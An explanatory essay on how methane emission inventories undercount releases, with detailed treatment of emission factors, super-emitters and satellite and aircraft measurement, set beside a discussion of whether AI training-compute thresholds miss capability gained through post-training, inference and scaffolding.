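# What methane inventories and AI training-compute thresholds fail to count

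## What methane inventories and training-compute thresholds count

A methane inventory is an official estimate of how much methane a country, region or company releases in a year. A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which a law presumes that an AI model needs extra scrutiny. Governments rely on both because it is hard to observe how much methane reaches the air or what an AI model can do. In each case officials count something more convenient, which leaves out part of what matters.

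Methane is the better-studied case because people have measured methane in the air. Measurements from aircraft and satellites showed that inventories had missed a large part of the oil and gas industry's emissions. Understanding how that happened can help people judge whether a compute threshold misses something similar, as far as the comparison holds.

### Methane and its inventories

Methane (CH4) is the main component of natural gas. It lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere, compared with centuries for carbon dioxide, but traps far more heat during that time, so cutting it slows warming fairly soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes yearly estimates of methane emissions. Its *Global Methane Tracker 2026* attributes nearly 30% of the rise in global temperature since the Industrial Revolution to methane. It puts the energy sector's emissions in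 2025 at nearly 150 million tonnes, including around 44 million from oil operations, close to 34 million from natural gas and 39 million from working coal mines.

About 80% of the methane from oil and gas escapes upstream, where companies extract, gather and process the fuel, and most of the rest escapes in transport. Some releases are deliberate. Certain tanks are designed to vent to the air, and crews empty a section of pipeline before repairing it. Other releases are accidental, caused by problems such as worn seals or leaking valves. Operators also burn off, or flare, unwanted gas. Complete burning turns the methane into carbon dioxide, but incomplete burning releases some of it.

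Because very little escaping methane passes through a meter, inventory compilers usually estimate it. They count equipment and activities (wells, tanks, kilometres of pipe) and multiply each count by an emission factor, the average amount of methane assumed to escape from one of them. The result, called a bottom-up estimate, depends heavily on the factors, and some of those are poor. According to the IEA, researchers who measured gas cookers in Latin American homes found emissions six to 19 times higher than the default factors in national inventories.

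Top-down estimates, which work back from methane in the air to its source, also have gaps. The IEA's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* explains that satellites with global coverage miss most individual leaks, while a technician with a handheld camera can find a faulty valve but covers only one site at a time. Full coverage therefore requires combining instruments.

More companies now measure at least part of the methane they release. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) gives the latest figures from the United Nations Environment Programme's methane-reporting scheme, whose 163 member companies produce 43% of the world's oil and gas. They reported about 2.5 million tonnes of methane, more than two thirds of it based on detailed measurements. That is only about 3% of the IEA's figure of roughly 78 million tonnes for the whole industry.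 The members may run much cleaner operations than other companies, and their reports may also be incomplete. The two totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

The IEA believes that most countries report too little methane. Its estimate for the energy sector is about 80% above the total that governments submit to the UN, according to *Energy-related methane emissions have still not reached a definitive peak*. But the IEA's figure is also partly calculated. Its *Global Methane Tracker 2026 Documentation* (2026) describes how analysts combine data on fuel operations with emission intensities for each country and type of production, drawing on measurement campaigns and published studies. Independent estimates are not always higher than reported figures. One satellite analysis put methane emissions from Chinese coal at around 14 million tonnes, where China had reported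 21 million. When two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and finding out which takes more work.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. The average error is the model's loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

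Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

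Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute. A developer or user can use more of it by letting the model reason at length or try a problem several times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how long 78 hacking challenges and 211 software tasks took people with how many tokens AI agents needed to complete them. Tasks that took people longer needed more tokens. A tester who caps tokens therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first and may underrate the model.

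The software around a model, which engineers call scaffolding, also affects what the model can do by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and writers from Google DeepMind, uses Anthropic's Claude Code as its example. Claude Code makes a general model a much better programmer by connecting it to tools and databases, with no additional training.

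All of this computing is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is about what a thousand of those chips would perform in a year at that speed.

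### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting to the US government above a higher threshold, 10^26. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

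Training compute was chosen partly because developers can estimate it in advance. They have to reserve chips and money before a big training run starts, so they can estimate the total FLOP and a regulator can be told about the model before it exists. Testing what a model can do gives better information about risk, but it requires a model that has already been built.

An engineer can also calculate compute easily, and a company that rents out chips can confirm roughly how much a customer used without learning any trade secrets. Universities and small firms fall below a high threshold because they can't afford large training runs.

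Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to capability, and researchers had found that it was. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate training compute to loss, show that loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored near zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, for years the models with the most training compute were generally the most capable, and the amount of training compute developers used grew about fourfold every year.

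Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as a first filter, with closer tests deciding what a developer must actually do. Missing a dangerous model is then a worse error than flagging a harmless one, because an evaluation can show that a flagged model is harmless, but the threshold gives nobody a reason to examine a model below it. Poor prediction of capability is therefore not, by itself, a strong objection to a threshold. A stronger objection would be that the models it misses need scrutiny.

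Heim and Koessler also argued for counting pretraining alone, because their scaling laws covered only pretraining, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the compute involved in fine-tuning was small, usually around 1% of pretraining and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They acknowledged, however, that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Including post-training in a simple sum of FLOP would therefore usually barely change the total, even if it greatly improved the model.

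Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of how developers improve models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pretraining runs to heavy reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 as examples. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise, though the timing is only weak evidence of cause. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own loss figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning. Changes in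 how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat, and pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

### Omission and displacement

When a count comes out too low, it helps to know whether the missing part was ever in it.

Suppose a family measures its food spending by adding up supermarket receipts. The parents also buy lunch at work, and leaving those lunches out is omission, because the count never covered them. If the parents then set a monthly limit on the supermarket total and the teenagers start ordering takeaways to get around it, that is displacement, because the spending moved out of the count in response to being counted.

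Omission and displacement need different fixes. Adding a line for lunches more or less permanently fixes the omission, since nobody was eating at work to keep the spending out of the budget. Adding a line for takeaways may just lead the teenagers to buy food at the corner shop instead. The family would do better to count everything that leaves the bank account, or to drop the limit that prompted the teenagers to shift their spending. A regulator who mistakes omission for displacement will look for evaders while an ordinary source goes unmeasured, and one who makes the opposite mistake will keep adding categories that people find ways to avoid.

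A Romanian well that dates from 1909 was still leaking methane more than a century later. If an inventory leaves out a well like that, the gap is an omission rather than evasion, because nobody moved the methane there to hide it. Omission and evasion are harder to tell apart in AI training. Epoch AI argues that training a model to reason adds more capability per FLOP than further pretraining does. A developer would want that gain even without a law, so a shift of effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning is not enough to show that anyone is avoiding a threshold.

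A count can also mislead when it is complete. An inventory may list a piece of equipment correctly but use an emission factor that is too low for it, and a FLOP may produce more capability than it did when lawmakers chose the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat this rise in capability per FLOP as gradual technical progress, distinct from active circumvention. The rise may already be substantial. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the company's strongest models may have used more. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have applied to the models below that figure even if the law counted every operation in every training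 stage.

Much of the missing methane was never in the inventories, so it did not "shift" out of sight, as people often say. Some laws count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds, despite the common claim that none do.

Checking a count starts with making it under the official rules and recording what they include. The result can then be compared with a measurement that doesn't depend on those rules, such as an aircraft survey over a gas field or a test of what a model can do with good tools and ample computing power to run on. If the two disagree, investigators need to find out why before they change the count, because adding a missing category, improving a conversion factor and prohibiting evasion each fix a different fault.

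## Building a methane inventory from emission factors, and why it comes out low

Until 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a national greenhouse gas inventory every April. It also published its methods and data, so outside researchers could check the oil and gas calculations for errors.

### From a list of equipment to a national total

As a formula, the bottom-up method of counts and emission factors is:

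total emissions = Σ (activityᵢ × emission factorᵢ)

The subscript i identifies each kind of source on the compilers' list, and each activity is a count, such as the number of gas wells. The US list has hundreds of entries, according to the EPA's webinar slides *Natural Gas & Petroleum Systems* (2024).

A wellhead is the assembly of valves and fittings on top of a well. For wellheads at gas wells in the western United States, the EPA's emission factor is about 36 cubic feet of methane a day, or 0.7 kg. An inventory would therefore list a region with 100,000 such wells as emitting about 25,500 tonnes a year from their wellheads, a figure that is calculated rather than measured. If the average wellhead really leaks 3.4 kg a day, as newer measurements suggest, actual emissions are nearly five times the inventory figure because the emission factor is too low.

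The counts are partly estimates too. The EPA takes the number of wells from a commercial database, but it estimates the number of separators or heaters per well from large operators' reports. For leak calculations, it has those reports only from 2015 onward. For most earlier years, it interpolates linearly between figures from 1990s studies and the 2015 figure.

For equipment leaks at gas wells, the EPA took its emission factors from a 1996 study that it produced with the Gas Research Institute, an industry research body. For oil wells, it took them from a 1996 American Petroleum Institute workbook. It applied both sets of factors to every year from 1990 to 2022, according to the EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024), a memo on possible revisions.

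Neither 1996 document reported new measurements. In *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*, Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021) traced the leak factors to just two measurement campaigns. The campaign in the eastern states quantified only about 100 leaks. Those states produced less than 5% of US gas then and produce around 28% now. The factor for a separator (a vessel that splits gas from liquids) was 0.9 cubic feet a day in the eastern data and 122 in the western data.

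The default factors that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers to countries without their own data also draw on some of the same measurements, so a country that uses them may repeat the American error in its own inventory.

### Errors in the factors and in the list

Researchers usually need the owner's permission to measure equipment on a well site. Companies that let them in may maintain their sites better than companies that refuse, but the difference is hard to estimate without data from the companies that refused. In 2016 Brandt, Heath and Cooley, in *Methane Leaks from Natural Gas Systems Follow Extreme Distributions*, listed this among the problems that better statistics would not solve. They also noted evidence that a widely used leak-measuring instrument reads too low in some conditions.

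Another error, clearest in storage tanks, comes from assuming that equipment works properly. Oil arriving in a tank gives off dissolved gas, which many operators pipe to a flare. The tank's roof has a thief hatch, a lid that workers open to take samples, and if somebody leaves it open or its seal fails, the gas escapes into the air. The EPA based its tank figures on company reports. The companies mostly entered temperatures and pressures into software that simulates how much gas a tank should give off, rather than measuring their tanks. The only fault the reports clearly covered was a stuck valve on the separator feeding the tank.

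Compilers also leave some sources off the list, which has the same effect as giving them a factor of zero. The EPA added abandoned wells in 2018, and large well blowouts and leaks on the customer's side of the gas meter in 2022, although methane had been escaping from all of them before then. Some equipment is on the list, but nobody knows how much of it there is. McMahon, a journalist, reports that when Brandt's team asked North Dakota regulators how many oil tanks the state had, they learned that the information was on paper forms in six filing cabinets.

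Some errors make the total too high. Pneumatic controllers use gas pressure to work valves, and they release a little gas each time. When the EPA reviewed newer measurements from production sites, the factor for "low-bleed" controllers rose almost fivefold, but the factor for intermittent controllers fell by about a third. Intermittent controllers account for most controller emissions, so correcting all the controller factors would have cut the controller total by around 14%.

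Old emission factors can be wrong in either direction, so their age alone doesn't explain why the inventory comes out low. Volunteer bias, ignored faults and missing equipment all tend to lower the total. Sampling usually does too, even when researchers choose their sites at random.

### Why a fair sample usually gives too low an answer

Suppose a gas field has 1,000 sites. Equipment at 990 of them leaks 1 kg of methane an hour per site. The other ten have serious faults, and each releases 200 kg an hour. The true total is 2,990 kg an hour, and the ten faulty sites contribute about two thirds of it.

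A survey team has the budget to visit 30 sites, so it picks them at random and multiplies their average by 1,000. No sample of 30 can give an estimate close to the true total of 2,990 kg an hour. About 74% of the time, the sample contains none of the ten bad sites. Every reading is then 1 kg, and the team reports 1,000 kg an hour, about a third of the true total. About 23% of the time, the sample contains exactly one bad site. The average is then (29 + 200) / 30, or 7.63 kg, and the team reports about 7,630. In the remaining 3% or so of cases, the sample contains two or more, and the estimate exceeds 14,000.

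The estimates average exactly 2,990 over all the samples the team might have drawn, so the method is statistically unbiased. But a compiler gets only one sample and may use the resulting factor for 30 years. Roughly three compilers in four would publish a number far below the truth, and they would see no sign of the error in their own data, because thirty identical readings look like a very precise result. A compiler who does find a 200 kg site might discard it as an outlier, which would put the estimate back at 1,000.

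More visits help, but slowly. A team that samples 100 sites still misses all ten bad ones about 35% of the time.

The trouble comes from the distribution's heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Very large values are rare, but a few of them can make up most of the total. Incomes behave this way, so adding the richest person in the country to a sample of 30 people would greatly raise their average income, while adding the tallest would hardly change their average height.

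Gas leaks vary in size as incomes do, but even more unequally. Brandt and colleagues gathered about 15,000 measurements from 18 data sets, covering wells, compressors, processing plants and city pipes. In the typical data set, the largest 5% of leaks released more than half of the gas. They call this top 5% super-emitters, whatever their absolute size, whereas the US regulatory definition starts at 100 kg an hour. Surveys had generally found measurable leaks in only 0.5% to 2% of components, so at most about one component in a thousand would be a super-emitter by Brandt's definition, and a crew could check several hundred valves and connectors without finding one.

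The EPA knew that leaks varied a lot and modelled the variation with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the leak sizes form a bell curve. This distribution is lopsided, but not enough to match the measured leaks. Brandt and colleagues fitted log-normal curves to 34 sets of measurements, each with more than 100 readings, and tested whether the readings could plausibly have come from the fitted curve. The test strongly rejected this for 31 of the 34 sets (p < 0.0001), and the curves consistently gave the biggest leaks too little weight. The EPA's stated uncertainty for the natural gas sector, from 19% below its estimate to 30% above, was therefore probably too narrow, mostly on the high side.

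Brandt and colleagues examined one data set in detail and found that the uncertainty around the average stayed wide even with 1,000 measurements. They also recommended against pooling studies to get a larger sample. Seven of the studies had measured leaks from threaded pipe connections, and when the researchers compared them two at a time, 20 of the 21 pairs looked like samples from different populations. Perhaps the devices differed, or operators maintained them differently, or the instruments gave inconsistent readings.

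### Which equipment accounts for the gap

Five years later all three co-wrote the Rutherford study, which pooled measurements anyway. The study argued that rare large leaks show up only in big samples, and that splitting the data by region would leave too few measurements in each part. That choice is reasonable but could be wrong, because the 2016 objection still applies.

The team collected about 3,700 measurements of individual components, such as valves, connectors and tank hatches, from six field studies, and used them to simulate the oil and gas industry. Each simulated separator or wellhead had a realistic number of components, which leaked about as often as components did in the field. The size of each leak came from a real measurement drawn at random. This repeated drawing is called bootstrapping. Because it uses the measurements themselves rather than a fitted curve, an occasional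 simulated well gets an enormous leak, as an occasional real well does. The team simulated about one million wells operating in 2015 and repeated the simulation 100 times.

The simulated wells and their equipment released 6.6 million tonnes of methane in the year (95% interval 6.1 to 7.1 million). The EPA's figure for the same part of the industry was 3.6 million. Rutherford and colleagues tested their result against studies that had measured whole sites from downwind. Emissions were 1.3% of the gas produced in the simulation and 1.4% in the downwind studies. The simulation also reproduced the few sites with very large emissions. Aircraft and satellite measurements support an emissions total higher than the EPA's.

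This is good evidence that the formula is sound. With better inputs, the same multiplication and addition gave roughly the total that off-site measurements had found, even though many researchers had suspected that adding up components could never capture super-emitters.

The new estimates were higher than the EPA's by about 2.3 million tonnes for storage tanks and about 1.4 million tonnes for leaks from other equipment. These differences add up to 3.7 million tonnes, more than the whole gap of 3.0 million, because the new estimates for everything else combined were about 0.7 million tonnes lower than the EPA's.

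Rutherford and colleagues estimated that leaks at the wellhead of a western gas well release 3.4 kg of methane a day, compared with the EPA's estimate of 0.7 kg. A smaller share of components leaked in their data, which on its own would have lowered the estimate. But each well had more components, and a leaking valve, connector or open-ended pipe released five to seven times as much as in the EPA's data. Fewer but much larger leaks are what one would expect if the old surveys had missed the rare, very large ones, but there may be other causes. The EPA's western leak rates drew on 445 measurements that included refineries and fuel terminals as well as wells, and most US production now comes from shale, unlike in the 1990s. Rutherford and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause.

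At oil tanks, the main difference was in faults (open hatches, rust holes and failed relief valves). These were about ten times as common and about ten times as large as in the EPA's figures, a combined difference of nearly a hundredfold. All the tank measurements came from a single campaign around Fort Worth, Texas, where the city had given researchers unusual access. Ground and aerial surveys elsewhere confirm that open hatches are common, but they don't establish how much gas an average one releases. The data are therefore thinnest for tank faults, which are the largest part of the explanation. The 95% interval reflects only the random drawing, not the chance that Fort Worth is unusual. Independent measurements support the total, so it deserves more confidence than the split between tanks and other equipment.

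### What the EPA changed afterwards

After 2021 the agency mostly extended and refined its list. It added blowouts and customer-side leaks in 2022. In 2023 it began estimating emissions from tanks, equipment leaks, controllers and some well maintenance separately for each oil and gas basin, then adding up the basins (EPA, 2023). In 2024 it included more abnormal leak events, but that year's inventory still used the 1996 factors for equipment leaks at wells and omitted storage-tank leaks.

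In December 2024 the EPA described the effects that adopting new emission factors derived from the Rutherford study would have. The table shows the main factors for gas wells, in cubic feet of methane a day per piece of equipment.

| Equipment | 1996 factor, East | 1996 factor, West | New factor under consideration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellhead | 7 | 36 | 156 |
| Separator | 0.9 | 122 | 169 |
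| Meters and piping | 9 | 53 | 124 |
| Dehydrator | 22 | 91 | 142 |
| Heater | 14 | 58 | 92 |

The change would have roughly tripled estimated equipment leaks at wells in 2022, from 544,000 tonnes to about 1.6 million. The new factors the agency proposed for controllers and pipelines in the same memo lowered the estimates somewhat. The total for all the sources under review would have risen by 37%, from 2.2 to 3.0 million tonnes.

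Higher factors for the same equipment explain only part of the increase. For oil wells, the old list included headers, the pipes that gather the flow from several wells, and assumed about one header for every four wells. The EPA proposed replacing headers with a broader category, meters and piping, and assuming nearly one set per well. That change would have raised the estimate for this equipment from 9,000 to 473,000 tonnes, which accounts for about 44% of the whole increase in leaks.

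The proposal also did little about tanks. For 2015, the year that Rutherford and colleagues studied, it would have added about 0.1 million tonnes for tank leaks, where they had found 2.3 million missing. It would have added about 2.4 million for other equipment, where they had found 1.4 million missing. The comparison is rough, because the EPA had revised its starting figures between the study and the proposal. The agency expected its new total to be closer to the atmospheric estimates, but the estimate for tanks might still have been too low and the one for other equipment too high. Such errors may not matter much for tracking national emissions, but they would mislead a company deciding whether to send its repair crew to the tank hatches or to the pipes.

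The EPA also wanted to use companies' own leak surveys where they existed, after raising the results to account for missed leaks. By 2022 operators had surveyed around 41% of wells, but those wells would have accounted for only about 6% of the leak total. Some of that difference is probably real, since companies can fix the leaks they find. Some may be because surveys miss large intermittent leaks, and the inventory figures alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

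None of this reached an official inventory. The agency had named 2026 as the earliest possible date, but it did not publish even its 2025 inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained the 2025 inventory through a freedom of information request and released it, CBS News reported. The United States then announced that it would leave the UN climate treaty, which requires the inventories, effective February 2027 (Environmental Defense Fund, 2026).

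In April 2026 the University of Maryland released an unofficial replacement for the EPA's inventory (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026) designed the replacement, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, for continuity with the EPA's series. The last official edition is still the one from 2024, with its leak factors from 1996. The company reports that supply many of the newer numbers may also stop, because the EPA proposed suspending most oil and gas reporting until 2034 in *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025).

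## Checking the inventory with aircraft and satellites

Researchers check an inventory by measuring atmospheric methane from a satellite, an aircraft or a van downwind of a site. Some measurements give a total for a whole region, and others give the emission rate of a single source.

### Measuring a whole region

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. A satellite instrument measures sunlight reflected from the ground, and the weaker those wavelengths are, the more methane the light has passed through. Air downwind of an oil field contains slightly more methane than air upwind. Researchers use that difference and the wind speed to calculate how fast the field is releasing gas.

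In a simplified example, if an oil field adds 20 parts per billion of methane to the air above it, the extra methane weighs about 0.114 grams per square metre of ground, because about 10 tonnes of air sits above each square metre. A wind of 5 metres a second, blowing over a field 200 km wide, moves the air above a million square metres past the downwind edge every second. That air carries 114 kg of extra methane a second, or about 410 tonnes an hour.

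Ordinary air contains around 1,900 parts per billion of methane, so this result depends on a difference of about 1%. An analyst who sets the background level 5 parts per billion too low will overestimate the emissions by a quarter. A 20% error in the wind speed changes the estimate by 20%.

In practice the wind varies and sources are scattered, so analysts use a method called inversion, which works backwards from many observations at once. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, describe how they did this with MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure methane from oil and gas regions. Their software traces air backwards from each observation, for up to 28 hours, to find which patches of ground it passed over. Each observation then gives an equation:

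methane at point i = background + Σ (Jᵢⱼ × sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the unknown emission rate of ground square j, which is 4 km across, and Jᵢⱼ is how much each unit of emission from that square raises the methane at point i. The analysts look for emission rates that fit all the observations, and the spread of rates that fit reasonably well gives the uncertainty. They add another 20% for errors in the weather data.

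Many inversions start from an inventory as a first guess and adjust it to fit the observations. MethaneSAT's inversion doesn't, so its totals are a more independent check on inventories. But those totals also include methane from cattle and landfills, and Williams and colleagues used inventories to divide each total among industries. In the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in west Texas and southeastern New Mexico, errors in this split matter fairly little because oil and gas account for around 90% of the methane. In their San Joaquin region in California, the share is only about 24%, so a mistake in the split could badly distort the oil and gas figure.

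### Measuring a single plume

For a single source, analysts can use the shape of the plume:

emission rate = effective wind speed × methane mass in the plume / plume length

Suppose an image shows a plume 1,000 metres long that contains 500 kg of methane, and the effective wind speed is 2 metres a second. Gas takes 500 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the source must release 500 kg every 500 seconds to keep the plume supplied. That is 1 kg a second, or 3,600 kg an hour.

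The effective wind speed is the speed at which the plume as a whole moves. Nobody measures it directly, so analysts usually estimate it from weather data for the wind near the ground, although the plume spreads upward into air that may be moving faster. If the true value in the example were 3 metres a second, the source would be releasing 5,400 kg an hour.

MethaneSAT's plume method uses a different calculation, which also depends on knowing the wind. Guanter, Roger and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT*, describe drawing larger and larger boxes around a plume and calculating how much more methane the wind carries out of each box than into it.

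Researchers test such methods by releasing gas at a metered rate and asking survey teams to estimate the rate. The IEA reports that in one recent trial at five sites, results from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments differed by up to a factor of ten. An estimate for one plume on one day is therefore rough. Adding up many plumes helps if the errors are random, but not if every team's wind data is biased the same way.

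Each instrument also has a detection limit, the smallest release it can distinguish from noise. In the formula Guanter and colleagues use, the limit is proportional to wind speed, pixel width and instrument noise, so doubling the wind speed doubles the smallest detectable leak. For MethaneSAT they estimate a limit of about 500 kg an hour over bright ground in light wind, and about 1,300 kg an hour on average. A regional total has no such cut-off for individual leaks. A thousand leaks of 2 kg an hour add 2 tonnes an hour to the air downwind, even though no plume is visible.

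### From a few passes to a year

An inventory covers a year, but an aircraft or satellite usually observes a site for only a moment. Suppose a satellite passes over a compressor station 20 times and detects a plume of 1,000 kg an hour on three of those passes. The average rate is 1,000 × 3/20 = 150 kg an hour, or about 1,300 tonnes a year. Assuming the plume continued all year would give 8,760 tonnes.

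Three sightings in 20 passes give only a rough estimate of how often the station emits. A station that emits anywhere from 3% to 38% of the time could plausibly produce that record, which puts the annual figure between roughly 300 and 3,300 tonnes. The calculation also assumes zero emissions during the other 17 passes, though the station may have been leaking at a rate below the detection limit.

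The need for this correction is clearest with the biggest plumes. In September 2024 MethaneSAT recorded a release of more than 100 tonnes an hour in the Appalachian basin. If it had lasted all year, it would have totalled nearly 900,000 tonnes. Guanter and colleagues looked for it in images from a weather satellite that photographs North America every five to ten minutes, found nothing, and concluded that the release had probably been brief.

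The best figures on how often sites emit come from GHGSat, a Canadian company whose satellites point at individual facilities. *Global energy sector methane emissions estimated by using facility-level satellite observations* (Jervis et al., 2025) reports that, among sites where GHGSat had detected methane, coal sites were emitting detectable amounts 48% of the time and oil and gas sites 16% of the time. If a satellite makes five independent passes over a site that emits detectable amounts 16% of the time, it has about a 42% chance of detecting nothing.

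### What the surveys found

Ground crews and aircraft had shown that the US inventory was too low before satellites could check individual oil fields around the world. Between 2012 and 2016, research teams measured emissions at many US sites, and Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) combined the results in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*. They relied mainly on instruments placed downwind of whole facilities, with little or no warning to the operator. This method captured every leak on a site and reduced the risk that only well-run companies would take part.

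They estimated that 13 million tonnes of methane were emitted in 2015, equal to 2.3% of the gas produced. The EPA's estimate was 8.1 million tonnes. They then compared their ground-based estimates with aircraft measurements for nine production areas that supply around 30% of US gas. The two totals differed by 11%, well within the uncertainty.

Both national figures cover the whole supply chain in 2015, so the years and areas match. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* reports that the EPA later lowered its estimate for that year, which widened the gap from about 60% to 70%. Alvarez and colleagues thought the inventory was missing emissions from malfunctions. They doubted that newer component factors would help, because an updated component inventory had come within about 10% of the EPA's. But Rutherford and colleagues later closed most of the gap with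 component measurements from a larger sample that included malfunctions.

Satellites extended the search to countries where few researchers had flown. TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, covers the whole planet every day, in pixels about 7 km by 5.5 km. In *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), Lauvaux, Giron and colleagues searched TROPOMI images from 2019 and 2020 and found more than 1,800 very large plumes, about 1,200 of them from oil and gas. They could reliably detect only sources releasing at least about 25 tonnes of methane an hour, 250 times the US threshold for a super-emitter.

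Together, these releases equaled 8–12% of the oil and gas emissions in national inventories, which had not included them. In Turkmenistan, they might double the official total. This comparison matches places and years less closely than the 2015 one. Lauvaux and colleagues left out offshore sites, which TROPOMI can't observe, and the Permian, where plumes run together. For countries other than the US, one of the two inventories they used was a 2012 edition extrapolated to 2020.

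Ehret, De Truchis and colleagues (2021), in *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, used sharper images from Sentinel-2, another European satellite, to look for smaller plumes at known oil and gas sites. They quantified more than 1,200 emissions and could detect releases down to about 2 tonnes an hour. They generally found many of these smaller plumes where TROPOMI had found the largest ones.

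The largest set of aircraft data comes from *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024), which combined 15 aerial campaigns over six US regions that produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. The researchers added simulated small leaks because the aircraft could detect only larger ones. They found that, on average, 2.95% of the gas produced was escaping, compared with an EPA figure of 1.01% (Classical WMHT, 2024).

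Loss rates varied widely around that average. The loss was about 0.75% in the Pennsylvania part of the Appalachian basin and 9.6% in the New Mexico part of the Permian, according to Gas Outlook's *Methane emissions from oil and gas 3x higher than official estimates*. Technology Networks (2024) reported that the team's estimates for the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado were no higher than the EPA's. All these percentages were published in March 2024, and some may have changed because the team has since released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*.

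The "three times too low" finding therefore applies to six regions, weighted towards oil. The flights took place over about a decade, and the team didn't calculate a national average, according to EnergyCapital HTX. A loss rate also depends on how much gas a region produces or sells. Williams and colleagues found that the Zagros Foldbelt, in Iran and Iraq, lost 18.6% of its marketed gas, compared with 2.6% for the Permian. Yet both released 0.16 kg of methane per gigajoule of oil and gas energy sold. The Zagros region mostly sells oil, so even a moderate amount of methane is a large share of the gas it sells.

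For 2023, Jervis and colleagues estimated that 3,114 oil, gas and coal facilities released 8.3 million tonnes of methane in plumes large enough for GHGSat to detect. That was 12% of the total in an inventory that maps countries' own reports, or 24% of the inventory's emissions in the places the satellites had observed. Most of the difference could be methane from smaller leaks and from places GHGSat wasn't observing, so these figures don't show that the inventory was eight times too high.

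GHGSat can test whether the inventory puts emissions in the right places. In an interview with Waldek for *Private satellites pinpoint methane emissions from oil, gas and coal facilities worldwide*, Jervis said that GHGSat's measurements and the inventory agreed moderately at the country level but very little in squares about 20 km across. An inventory spreads emissions over a map according to where the equipment is, so it can rank countries reasonably well but be a poor guide to which gas field needs repairs.

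### MethaneSAT and the Permian

The Environmental Defense Fund launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025. In February 2026 the MethaneSAT team published results for 45 regions that produce half the world's onshore oil and gas. Emissions were 50% higher than in the two inventories the team used for comparison. In basins where gas supplied at least 20% of the energy produced, emissions were three times as high as in the inventories. In basins where gas supplied a smaller share, they were 30% lower than in the inventories.

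Only the US inventory is a government's. For other countries, the team used EDGAR, a research database that applies general emission factors to many countries. Earlier atmospheric studies of Iran had found emissions below EDGAR's figure and closer to what Iran reports to the UN. A result 30% below EDGAR may therefore be weak evidence about the accuracy of official inventories.

The Permian showed the largest gap. MethaneSAT's estimate was 410 tonnes an hour, compared with 104 in the EPA's inventory, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*. The EPA replied, correctly, that the satellite's observations didn't overlap in time with any emissions data it had published. Williams and colleagues compared the same area, but their observations date from 2024 and 2025, while the EPA's map of emissions is for 2020.

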